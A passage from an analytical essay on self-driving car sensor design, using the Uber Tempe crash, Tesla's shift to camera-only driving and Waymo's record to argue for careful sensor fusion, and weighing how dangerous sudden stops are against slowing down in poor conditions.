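The Tempe car illustrates both sides of the argument. It had a lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras, and radar was the first to detect the woman and estimate her speed. Less than half a second later, the software used lidar data to give her a different label and discarded the estimate. The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations,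 which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

Conflicts between sensors are real, and in Tempe they were one reason for removing a protection that might have saved a life. But the engineers fixed them within nine months by moving Uber's radars to another frequency and agreeing when each system has priority. I take that as evidence for combining sensors carefully, and against Musk's conclusion that a car is better off without the extra ones.

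The evidence from Tesla's own cars also leans against Musk, though none of it is a controlled comparison. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a *Washington Post* report in which former employees, test drivers and officials described more crashes and near misses after Tesla removed radar. NHTSA found that some of the needless braking in Tesla's data matched the switch to cameras, so removing radar may have made the cars brake needlessly more often as well as making them less able to detect obstacles in fog. Tesla has also given NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the tests behind it.

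The two companies' safety records are limited evidence about sensor choice, because Tesla and Waymo differ in much more than their sensors. Electrek (2026) puts the crash rate of Tesla's camera-only taxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with a safety monitor on board. Musk also cited Waymo's supposed inability to drive on highways as proof of his point, but Futurism points out that Waymo had been testing there since 2024. Dolgov concedes that cameras alone are a reasonable choice for a product that assists a driver, which is what FSD still is. However, a driver is less able to compensate for the cameras in fog, because it obscures the driver's view too.

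### When stopping is unsafe

A warehouse cart whose sensors may be unreliable can stop where it is, and the worst result is usually a blocked aisle. A drone falls if it cuts its motors. If it hovers instead, it needs working sensors to hold its position and a place to land before the battery runs out. A car can stop in fast traffic, but other vehicles could then hit it.

Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* adds that both cars had stopped on freeways before the impact. Tesla redacted the reasons, so nobody outside the company can tell whether uncertain camera input contributed to the stops. The crashes show how much NHTSA's verdict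 on needless braking depended on the cars never coming to a complete stop.

Uber's records give a weaker hint that needless stops may lead to rear-end crashes. Before the Tempe crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of those 25 followed a needless or unexpected stop.

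When stopping is dangerous, the corridor robot's cautious rule changes too. Suppose a needless stop carries a loss of 20 instead of 1, because a heavy vehicle is following close behind. The worst-case threshold for a sensor that may be clean or dirty then rises from −0.5 to about 0.47. With a dirty sensor, the robot now misses 6% of obstacles, ten times as many as before, and its highest expected loss rises from 0.35 to 3.2. The expected loss from stopping every time rises from 0.5 to 10 per decision. No threshold makes this robot safe, so its designer has to work on a second sensor or on a fallback other than stopping dead.

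For a car, one obvious cautious option is to slow down early. At 40 mph, the driver in the earlier calculation needs about 50 metres to stop instead of 104. Tesla's FSD V15, released in November 2026, changed how the car sets its speed in bad weather, according to 试驾备忘录. Slowing down has its own risk if the traffic behind keeps its speed, but the closing speed is lower than if the car stopped. Traffic moving at 65 mph closes on a car doing 40 mph at 25 mph, and on a stationary car at 65 mph.
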